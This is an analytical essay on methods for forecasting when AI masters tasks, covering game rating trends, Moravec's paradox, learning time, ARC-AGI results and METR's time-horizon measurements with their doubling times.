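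After Deep Blue's victory, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions. He compared experts' guesses with two extrapolations, one from programs' yearly rating gains and one from the number of positions they searched per second. He concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's four best players, along with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

Of the dated forecasts above, Levy's article was the most accurate, with no error by his own account. Kaufman was off by two years, and the rating graph and the median expert were each off by three. Forecasts based on search speed were worse. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had his program Belle play against copies of itself that searched to different depths, and found that each extra move of depth added about 200 points. From such results Hsu's team projected in 1990 that a machine searching 14 or 15 moves deep would reach 3400. Deep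 Blue searched about 13 moves deep, so by the same rule its rating should have been between 3000 and 3200. Regan's estimate of its rating, 2850, is 150 to 350 points lower, equivalent to three to seven years of progress.

Thompson's later experiment with Joe Condon had already found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. Self-play probably also exaggerates the benefit of depth, since the deeper copy's search covers everything the shallower copy's does. In the same year as Hsu's projection, Hans Berliner's rival team argued that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a champion in the foreseeable future. Regan places Deep Blue between the two predictions.

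All these errors depend on counting the 1997 match win as mastery. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in 1997. Its combined score of 5.5 points out of 12 implies a rating about 30 points below his. AI Impacts dates mastery to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above Kasparov's highest rating of 2851. By that standard, the mean answer from 1989 was off by one year, and the date from the rating graph was 12 years early.

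### Forecasts for Go

Go has a far larger state space than chess, and its programs were much further behind human players. Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, through the amateur dan grades to 9 dan professional. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) reports that programs were better than beginners by 1987. In March 2014 Crazy Stone, by the French programmer Rémi Coulom, beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone head start. Asked when a machine would win without a head start, Coulom said "maybe ten years", and added that he didn't like to make predictions. Levy had been predicting that programs would reach world champion level around 2035.

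*The New Chess World Champion* (Regan, 2014) describes a way to compare games by their range of human skill. Two players are one class apart if the stronger scores 75% against the weaker, a gap of almost exactly 200 Elo points. The Hungarian psychologist László Mérő counted the classes between an adult beginner and the world champion and called the total the game's depth. Regan recalled the depths as 10 for checkers and backgammon, 11 for chess and bridge, 14 for shogi and 25 for Go.

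Depth predicts the order of mastery well. Across backgammon, checkers, chess, shogi and Go, its rank correlation with the dates of mastery in the previous section is 0.975. State-space size predicts the order equally well for the classic board games, but it does not explain backgammon's place in it. Bridge is an exception, since it is as deep as chess but programs failed to reach the grandmaster level forecast for 2000. Depth also depends on what counts as a contest. If a coin toss decides half of all games, nobody can score more than 75%, and the depth falls to one.

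Depth did much worse at predicting timing. At the time, programs were close to the best humans at shogi. Go was 11 classes deeper than shogi, so at nine years per class, programs would have taken 99 more years to reach the same level at Go. Regan warned against relying on this estimate, because chess programs had also improved in jumps when programmers found better algorithms. AlphaGo beat a professional ten months later.

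| Date | AlphaGo's opponent | Score | Implied rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 | No finite value |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 241 |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | 3–0 | No finite value |
| October 2017 | New version against that of May | 89–11 | 363 |

Coulom's ten-year forecast was more than eight years too long, and Levy's date was about 18 years too late if the match against Ke Jie is the milestone. Their forecasts were not unusual. Cauwet and Teytaud wrote in *Human vs Machine*, just before the match with Lee Sedol, that people had not expected a program to beat a professional for another ten years or so.

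Grace uses the October 2017 result to decide when AI passed the best human. A new version 363 points stronger than the May version would be level with Ke Jie even if the May version could win only 11% of games against him. The May version had just won all three of its games against him, so she takes 2017 as the date.

AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs was the bigger break from the trend. It won 99.8% of its games against them, which implies a gap of about 1,080 rating points, or more than 20 years of progress at the chess rate of 50 points a year. The estimate is rough, because a handful of extra losses would cut it by hundreds of points and some of the opponents were weak, but Go programs had never made a jump of that kind.

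Miles Brundage, a researcher forecasting AI progress at the time, replied that AlphaGo was not much of a surprise given the improvements in hardware and data and the effort behind it (Constantin, 2017, *performance trends in ai*). Earlier Go programs came from small teams with modest computers. Brundage plotted AlphaGo's rating against the hardware it ran on, and the rating rose with more hardware.

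The argument is a persuasive explanation, but it would have been hard to use as a forecast. Before the match, nobody had published a trend for Go adjusted for hardware and effort, so nobody could measure how far AlphaGo departed from it. Hardware also can't account for everything, because AlphaGo's neural networks played about as well as the best earlier programs even when they chose moves without any search.

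### When a rating trend breaks

Rating trends continue as long as the factors driving them improve smoothly. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, and that improvements were mostly small and frequent enough to form a smooth curve over several years. In chess, computers became steadily faster while programmers refined one basic method for decades.

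Ratings can rise above their trend when a developer spends far more than earlier ones did, or when a different method replaces the old one. Both happened with AlphaGo. A forecaster could have anticipated the spending, because a large company could clearly afford more than the hobbyists and university groups who wrote Go programs. When forecasting from ratings, it is therefore worth estimating how much of the gap a sudden increase in spending could close.

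Ratings fall below their earlier trend as play nears perfection. Felten imagines a chess player who makes one imperfect move in every two games. She would play half her games perfectly and draw them, so she would score at least 25% even against a perfect opponent. That opponent could therefore be rated at most about 190 points higher. Felten cites an estimate by Regan that perfect chess would be rated about 3600. That is about 700 points above any human, so the ceiling didn't affect forecasts of when programs would beat the champion. It would matter in a game that the best people already play almost perfectly.

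### How long AI took to cross the human range

A forecaster may have only a program that plays like a beginner, with no rating trend. AI Impacts has estimated, for four games, how long programs took to go from beginner level to the level of the best humans.

| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best humans | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
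| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 |

The figures for StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, are the weakest. Korzekwa (2020) bases the starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional but not the world's best. The result also depends on how fast the program may issue commands. AI Impacts calls its draughts data somewhat unreliable because the main source gave conflicting accounts.

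If the table is a guide, a beginner-level program is two to five decades from mastery. That spread is too wide to give a useful date, and knowing the range of human ratings doesn't narrow it. Draughts took about 3.8 years per class and chess 4.5. Go, the deepest game, took the least time per class, between 1.2 and 2 years, depending on when programs reached beginner level after the first attempt in 1968.

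A forecast made in 1998 from the draughts and chess durations would have put StarCraft mastery between 2036 and 2047. But the shorter durations of later games don't prove that progress sped up. StarCraft came out in 1998, so any mastery by 2020 had to take 22 years or less. The table also includes only games that AI had mastered by 2020, which makes the typical duration look shorter than it is.

These durations measure how long people took to find good enough methods and computers, but the training itself can be much quicker. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and within hours was stronger than the best existing program, Stockfish. Van den Herik gives the result of their match as 28 wins for AlphaZero, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of 100 rating points. A program at beginner level may therefore be anywhere from hours to decades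 away from mastery, depending on whether researchers already have a method.

### Extrapolating Atari scores

Brundage also made his own forecasts for specific dates, using scores on old Atari video games. Researchers scale these scores so that 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional human tester. A system's median score over several dozen games summarizes its performance. Like a rating gap, this median compares the machine with a person, but it is based on points in the game instead of wins against an opponent.

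In spring 2016 Brundage extended the trend in the best median score, once as a straight line and once as an exponential curve, and forecast 190–250% by the end of the year. When he checked the forecast in January 2017, two new DeepMind papers had reported scores, one near the bottom of his range and one near the top. The higher score counted because the forecast concerned the best system.

He then forecast a median for the end of 2017 of 300–500% with 80% confidence and 400–500% with 60% confidence. DeepMind's Ape-X reached 434% that autumn, which was within both ranges. He also gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, and AlphaStar did.

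This is a good record over a short period. The Atari forecasts covered less than a year, on a benchmark where several research groups were publishing new scores every few months. The straight line and the exponential curve still gave nearly the same values at the end of 2016, so that result couldn't show which was right. The median also doesn't measure performance on the hardest games, since a system can have a median of 400% across 57 games and still score zero on 28 of them.

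### Rating test questions

Most tasks have no opponent. *AGI-Elo* (2025) extends ratings to them by treating each test question as a player. An AI model wins by answering the question correctly and loses otherwise. Repeated contests give models and questions ratings on one scale, covering tests of vision, language and action. A model rated 1700 should answer a question rated 1500 correctly 76% of the time. The mathematics is the same as in item response theory, with the constant a set to about 0.0058.

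The gap between the best model and the hardest questions appeals to forecasters because it looks like the rating gap between Deep Thought and Kasparov. Combined with a yearly gain in ratings, it would give a date for mastering the whole test.

That fails for a question no system has solved, for the same reason that AlphaGo's 5–0 win has no finite value in the table. Every finite rating predicts that systems will sometimes solve the question, so a higher rating always fits a record of only failures better. Under the ordinary update rule, the question's rating rises with each failed attempt. Suppose the question and a model both start at 1700, K is 32, and the model's rating stays fixed.

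| Failed attempts | Question's rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1700 |
| 10 | About 1830 |
| 100 | About 2190 |
| 1,000 | About 2600 |

At 50 points a year, changing only the number of attempts moves the forecast from less than three years away to 18 years away, even though the question's difficulty stays the same.

*AGI-Elo* allows humans to be rated alongside models, so a question that no model has solved still gets a finite rating if some people solve it. The forecast then depends on people and machines finding the same questions hard. A question that nobody has solved, such as an open problem in mathematics, still gets no finite rating.

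## How long people take to learn a skill

Learning time is the amount of practice a person needs to become good at a task. It applies to nearly all tasks, including most of those with no opponents to rate or positions to count. It is often easy to find, because schools, employers and driving examiners already know roughly how long training takes.

Learning time differs from expert time, which is how long a trained person takes to do the task once. An American radiologist trains for about nine years after college and then reads a chest X-ray in a few minutes. A person can learn to address wedding invitations by hand in a minute, but addressing 500 of them takes a weekend. Learning time also depends on the standard the learner has to reach. Most people can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but becoming a grandmaster usually takes about ten years of serious practice.

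Learning time covers only practice within one life. Children recognise cats by about age two without lessons, using eyes and brains that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. An ability's evolutionary age, meaning how long ago it appeared among human ancestors, can be very great even when its learning time is short. Algebra, by contrast, is a recent invention that takes pupils years to learn.

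### Two opposite predictions

The common-sense prediction is that AI will master last whatever takes people longest to learn. It has three premises.

1. A skill takes people a long time to learn because it contains a lot to know.
2. A machine has to acquire the same knowledge, from programmers or from training.
3. The more knowledge a skill contains, the longer developers need to get it into a machine.

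By this reasoning, AI should drive a car long before it plays championship chess.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted the opposite. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". People now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec (1991) gave a fuller argument with four premises in *The Universal Robot*.

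1. Human ancestors have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
2. Natural selection has therefore organised large parts of the brain to see and move efficiently, but not to reason efficiently.
3. People don't notice how much work seeing and moving involve, because everybody can do both.
4. A computer inherits none of this, so it has to do all the work.

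By this reasoning, championship chess should come long before driving.

The two arguments differ on where a human learner starts. In the common-sense argument, people start from nothing, so a short learning time means there is little to learn. If Moravec is right, people are born with most of what they need for some skills, and a short learning time shows only how much they still had to learn.

Moravec drew his evidence from his own field, robotics. When researchers in the early 1970s attached cameras and robot arms to computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two chess computers of grandmaster strength, but no robot that could reliably move the pieces. Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perception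 and movement. He noted that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, a rate that would close a millionfold gap in forty years, by 2031.

### Testing both on pairs of tasks

The table sets two skills that people learn quickly against two that they learn slowly. The learning times are rough.

| Task | Practice people need | Mastery by AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
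| Recognising objects in photographs | None beyond early childhood | 2015 | Fewer errors than a practised person |
| Driving | About 65 hours | 2020 | Driverless taxis open to the public |
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers | Several years of school arithmetic | By the 1950s | Correct answers |
| Championship chess | Ten years or more | 1997 | Beat the world champion |

The date for photographs comes from ImageNet, a contest in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses at each. A neural network cut the best error rate from about 26% to 15% in 2012, and another reached 3.6% in 2015, below the human rate of 5.1%. The human rate came from Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student who first practised on 500 pictures because the categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog. Sorting photographs to that standard therefore also takes people time to learn.

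British learner drivers average about 45 hours of lessons and 20 of private practice, while self-driving cars took decades to develop. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself most of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, but Waymo, Google's driverless-car project, didn't open rides without a driver to the public until 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

The driving figure also shows a problem with the measure, which depends on when counting starts. A 17-year-old learner has already spent 17 years judging distances, avoiding obstacles and guessing what other people will do. Learning to drive takes 65 hours counted from the first lesson, but longer than learning chess if those earlier years are included.

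Picking out the cats in a photograph contrasts most sharply with multiplication. Programs didn't match people at it until the 2010s, as Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*.

Across the four tasks, the rank correlation between how long people take to learn a task and when AI mastered it is −0.6. This favours Moravec's prediction of a negative correlation over the common-sense prediction of a positive one. But with only four tasks, random rankings would give a correlation at least this negative about one time in five.

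Moravec's dates were much less accurate than his ordering. In 1991 he expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients to arrive between 2000 and 2010, but nobody could buy one in 2010. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) compares human abilities to a landscape and computers to a rising flood. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. Moravec expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century.

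Some skills that AI was expected to master last came early. Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot was doing backflips in 2017, and chatbots were holding fluent conversations by 2023, but AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for which contestants study for years, only in 2025. Hand-eye coordination fits the expected order better, since no robot can yet take over a plumber's job.

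### The objection that the tasks were hand-picked

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks Moravec's paradox may come from the choice of examples. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he observes that nobody has tested the paradox on a proper sample of tasks. He sorts tasks into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
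|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Noughts and crosses, judging how bright an image is | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, identifying hit songs |

Researchers mostly discuss tasks like football, which is easy for people but hard for AI, and web search, which is the reverse. Football interests them because people show that it can be done, and web search because it is so useful. They have no reason to discuss noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, and little progress to report on predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. Suppose there were 100 tasks, 25 of each kind. Difficulty for people would not help predict difficulty for AI across all 100. But among the 50 tasks that researchers discuss, every task that is hard for people would be easy for AI, and every task that is easy for people would be hard for AI.

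The four tasks in the earlier table are open to the same objection, and adding three more shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Noughts and crosses takes minutes to learn, and a Cambridge computer played it perfectly in 1952. Go takes about as long to learn as chess, and AI mastered it in 2016. Olympiad mathematics also takes about that long, counting school, and AI mastered it in 2025. With these included, the correlation changes from −0.6 to about 0.37, which favours the common-sense view that AI takes longer to master skills that people take longer to learn. These three tasks were also hand-picked.

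Even if Moravec's paradox holds for interesting tasks, a forecaster can't easily use it, because whether a task counts as interesting depends partly on how hard it turns out to be for AI, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict. For example, predicting stock prices is hard for people, so a forecaster who relied on the paradox would wrongly expect it to be easy for machines.

Narayanan also thinks the paradox has misled people. Computer vision was its standard example until performance jumped around 2012. Most of the ideas behind that jump dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but researchers had not been using graphics chips to run them. He warns that confidence that robots are far off could prove wrong in the same way.

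On the other side, he argues that reasoning has been easy for machines only in closed domains with fixed rules, and that no one has yet built AI that reasons well enough to replace experts in law or scientific research. He suggests that this is partly because a program can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good. Mathematics fits this explanation, because a computer can check a proof. In 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis.

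### The case for keeping the paradox

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, accepts that Moravec's version is too simple, because communication is an ancient skill yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. He argues instead that an ability will be hard for machines if it is old and if doing it better also helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication, he argues, came under little evolutionary pressure until humans had a culture, because speaking well is of little use to an animal whose companions can't.

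He also clarifies the evolutionary argument. Evolution could pass on the brain's layout and its way of learning, but it can't have written the skills themselves into the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take around 100 terabytes to record, and the genome holds less than one gigabyte. A toddler learns to see quickly because she has inherited an excellent method of learning to see, while AI developers have to find their own method or make up for the lack of one with more data.

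On this account, nearly everybody ends up good at abilities that evolution has improved for a long time, and people call them easy. At other abilities, the best people are far ahead of the typical person. Erdil therefore suggests measuring the gap between the median person and the best after equal training, and expecting AI to master the tasks with the widest gaps first. In December 2024, he used this gap and the amount of available training data to forecast that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, and arts such as novels and music before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

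Two years later, the predicted order looks right. AI has proved open conjectures and handles software tasks that take experts many hours, while people still do the plumbing. The forecast deserves more credit than Moravec's examples, which he chose in hindsight. But by the end of 2024 language models were already writing code and robots were struggling with physical tasks, so extending existing trends would have given much the same list.

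Board games are evidence against the measure itself. By Mérő's count, Go has more than twice as many classes of skill as chess, so by Erdil's rule AI should have mastered Go first, but it mastered Go 19 years after chess. The comparison isn't quite fair to Erdil, because he wants training held equal and a champion has trained far longer than a beginner. He also calls the gap one signal among many and says it doesn't always work well. Still, the spread of human skill is best known in games, and in games a wider spread has gone with later mastery.

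### What a fair test would need

A fair test of this measure would draw tasks at random from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a government catalogue of what workers do, so that it included dull tasks and tasks AI does badly. The testers would have to set the standard for mastering each task before looking up what AI can do, and decide whether to count learning time from birth or from the first lesson. They would also need to keep the tasks AI hasn't mastered and rank them last, because dropping them would remove the hardest cases.

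It would also take about 16 tasks for a correlation of 0.5 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and many more for a weaker correlation.

Differences in effort are harder to account for. Moravec himself pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 most AI researchers worked on machines performing about a million instructions per second, while computer makers lent their fastest hardware to chess programmers for the publicity. AI may have mastered chess before vision partly for that reason. A test that ignores spending would treat progress due to the popularity of chess as evidence that chess is easy.

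### How much practice machines need

Learning time can also serve as a yardstick for the machine. Learning efficiency compares the practice a machine needs to reach a standard with the practice a person needs:

practice ratio = machine's practice ÷ person's practice

A ratio of 1 means that they learn equally fast, and a higher ratio means that the machine learns more slowly.

Atari games were the usual test in the 2010s. The professional testers whose scores are set as 100% practised each game for about two hours. DeepMind's DQN, which in 2015 reached at least 75% of the human score on 29 of 49 games, played each game for the equivalent of 38 days, about 460 times as long as the testers. Ape-X, which fulfilled Brundage's forecast for 2017, needed about twelve years of play per game, about 50,000 times as long as the testers.

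By 2021, a program called EfficientZero reached a median of 109% of the human score after two hours of play, a practice ratio of about 1. Its test covered only 26 games, which researchers had picked because existing methods could already learn them. High practice ratios had been a poor predictor of progress, since within four years better methods removed what looked like a deep difference between people and machines.

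### ARC-AGI, a test built from things people learn at once

AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning efficiency. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change such as filling every closed shape with red. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve these puzzles and games without training. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, while leading AI systems scored below 1%.

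ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, measured how quickly people learn the games in ARC-AGI-3. It paid about 500 members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions, and they attempted about nine games per session, or about ten minutes a game. ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions, so a player who makes many wrong moves before finding the answer scores lower. ARC Prize first used the second-best person on each level as the standard, but it now uses the median person. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could distort the earlier standard.

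| Version | Released | Early AI score | Later AI score | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5% in 2024 | 87.5% in December 2024 | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% in November 2025 | 91.25% in December 2026 | At most 21 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% in March 2026 | 99.9% in September 2026 | About six months |

The early scores for ARC-AGI-1 come from OpenAI's language models, which took four years to rise from 0% to 5% (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from the winning entries in ARC Prize's yearly contest, where entries have to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the latest contest.

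The ARC-AGI-3 result depends heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes back its moves. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra kept only the notes it chose to write and scored 62.7%. With one that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which headlines compared with the 99.9%, came from the standard harness. By December the best score with the standard harness was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2.

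The harness also accounts for part of what looked like a clear case of Moravec's paradox. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet did badly at games that people learn in ten minutes. The original setup had removed most of the model's memory as it played, and OpenAI tripled its score by letting it keep its reasoning and condense long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

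Astra also learned efficiently. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had guessed that AI would still need far more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. This was disproved in less than six months. This kind of learning also doesn't require a leading lab's model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline system, built on an openly available model, that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 without any training on the test games. The system wrote down the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out.

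The puzzles were easy for people to learn, but this did not predict that AI would take long to master them. AI systems did fail each version when it appeared, but the designers were looking for tasks that people find easy and AI fails, so these failures are weak evidence about easy tasks in general. This is Narayanan's selection problem, except that here the selection was deliberate. The time AI systems took to reach a high score fell from five years to six months while the puzzles stayed easy for people, so human learning time can't explain the difference.

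These scores don't account for what a model learned before it saw the test. Astra had trained on an enormous quantity of text, much as an adult brings decades of experience to a new game. Systems without that background do much worse. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on the puzzles alone, and it scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. A larger one, with 76 million parameters, has since reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

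ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. Most people find that hard too, so the new version may have to drop the defining feature of the first three, which was that people found the tasks easy.

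## How long an expert takes to do the task

In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave managers a rule of thumb in the *Harvard Business Review*. If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, he wrote, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. The rule depends only on how long people take to use a skill, regardless of how long they need to learn it.

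Ng was roughly right about one-second tasks, although "soon" could mean several years. For example, people can tell at once what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". At a contest in July 2016, the best program got 58% of such questions right, when guessing would have scored about 45%. By 2019, language models were scoring about 90%. Ng's rule doesn't cover longer tasks, and AI could already do some of them. Lee Sedol spent minutes on single moves in the match he lost to AlphaGo eight months before Ng's article came out.

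The rule would be more useful if the cutoff rose over time, because a forecaster could then ask when it would reach an hour or a month. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested describing AI systems by this cutoff, and METR published the first measurements in 2025. METR estimated that in 2019 GPT-2 could do software tasks that take an expert about two seconds.

### How METR measures a time horizon

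*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which starts with a set of tasks that a computer can score. The first version had 170 tasks: 66 that take a person a few seconds, 97 software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

| Expert time | Task |
|---|---|
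| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times as fast |

METR then timed paid professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's expert time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

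Next, each AI system attempted each task about eight times, working alone with software tools. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, it set the pass mark at human level.

The last step is to fit a curve to each system's results:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert takes to do the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula from the first section, with log h as the system's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. But t is based on how long people take, so a task has a difficulty even if no AI has ever solved it.

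When t equals h, the fraction t ÷ h is 1 and the chance of success is one half. The formula also gives the expert time at which a system succeeds at any other rate p:

horizon at rate p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

### A worked example

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). At an 80% success rate, 1 ÷ p − 1 is one quarter, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1 ÷ β), which makes β about 0.815. With this β, the curve gives GPT-5's chance of success on a task of any length.

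| Expert time | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 29 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a single faulty task could distort the result.

Even the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) points out that a two-parameter curve can't fit the easy and hard ends independently. If a system improves only on the hardest tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower and the 80% horizon can fall.

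An AI system with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is more likely to solve some of them than others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at the same task all ended the same way 83% of the time. If attempts were independent, METR's curve would imply about 60%. After a system fails a two-hour task, a second attempt is therefore less than 50% likely to succeed.

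The horizon also doesn't measure how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, not one long task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

### How well expert time explained success

In the 2025 paper, the logarithm of expert time accounted for about 80% of the variation in AI systems' average success rate on each task, a correlation of about −0.9. The systems also tended to solve the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between systems, so it makes sense to give each task a single difficulty.

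The figure is high partly because the test averaged over many systems, which smooths out the tasks on which one system did unusually well or badly. The tasks also ran from one second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000, and almost any sensible measure would separate tasks that far apart. Forecasters usually want to know about tasks two or ten times as long as those AI can do now, and expert time can be a much weaker guide over that narrower range.

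Longer tasks may be harder partly because they give agents more chances to make a fatal mistake. If agents made such mistakes at a constant rate per hour of expert time, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 is 0.32. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The success rate therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant rate of mistakes would imply, because models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones.

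Agents can also recover from a mistake if they notice it. The researchers read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only two. The most common failure had become giving up too early, which o1 did in 16 attempts.

### Doubling times

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. That is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or one every 193 days. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend line through all the leading models and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

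In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which had 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the estimate for recent models became much shorter.

| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Version 1.0, all 2025 models | Since 2019 | 196 days |
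| Version 1.0 | Since 2023 | 165 days |
| Version 1.0 | Since 2024 | 109 days |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | About 110 days |

The same models had different horizons when METR changed its set of tasks. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, to 320 minutes. Lower horizons for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend line steeper, which shortens the estimated doubling time. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. Forecasts based on the doubling time therefore depend partly on which tasks were chosen.

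### Why tasks ran out above 16 hours

To place a system's 50% point precisely, METR needs many tasks that the system solves only some of the time. By early 2026, few such tasks were left. Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks rated at longer than eight hours, and no task in the set took longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

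A simplified calculation shows how little evidence remained. Treat all 31 long tasks as eight-hour tasks and use a β of 0.8.

| 50% horizon | Chance on an eight-hour task | Expected successes out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 64% | 19.7 |
| 32 hours | 75% | 23.3 |
| 64 hours | 84% | 26.1 |

A system with a 64-hour time horizon would have fewer than three more successes than one with a 32-hour horizon, and chance alone moves the count by about 2.4 in either direction, so METR could hardly tell the two apart.

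When there are few long tasks, results on short ones also affect the estimate more than they should. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The few careless failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

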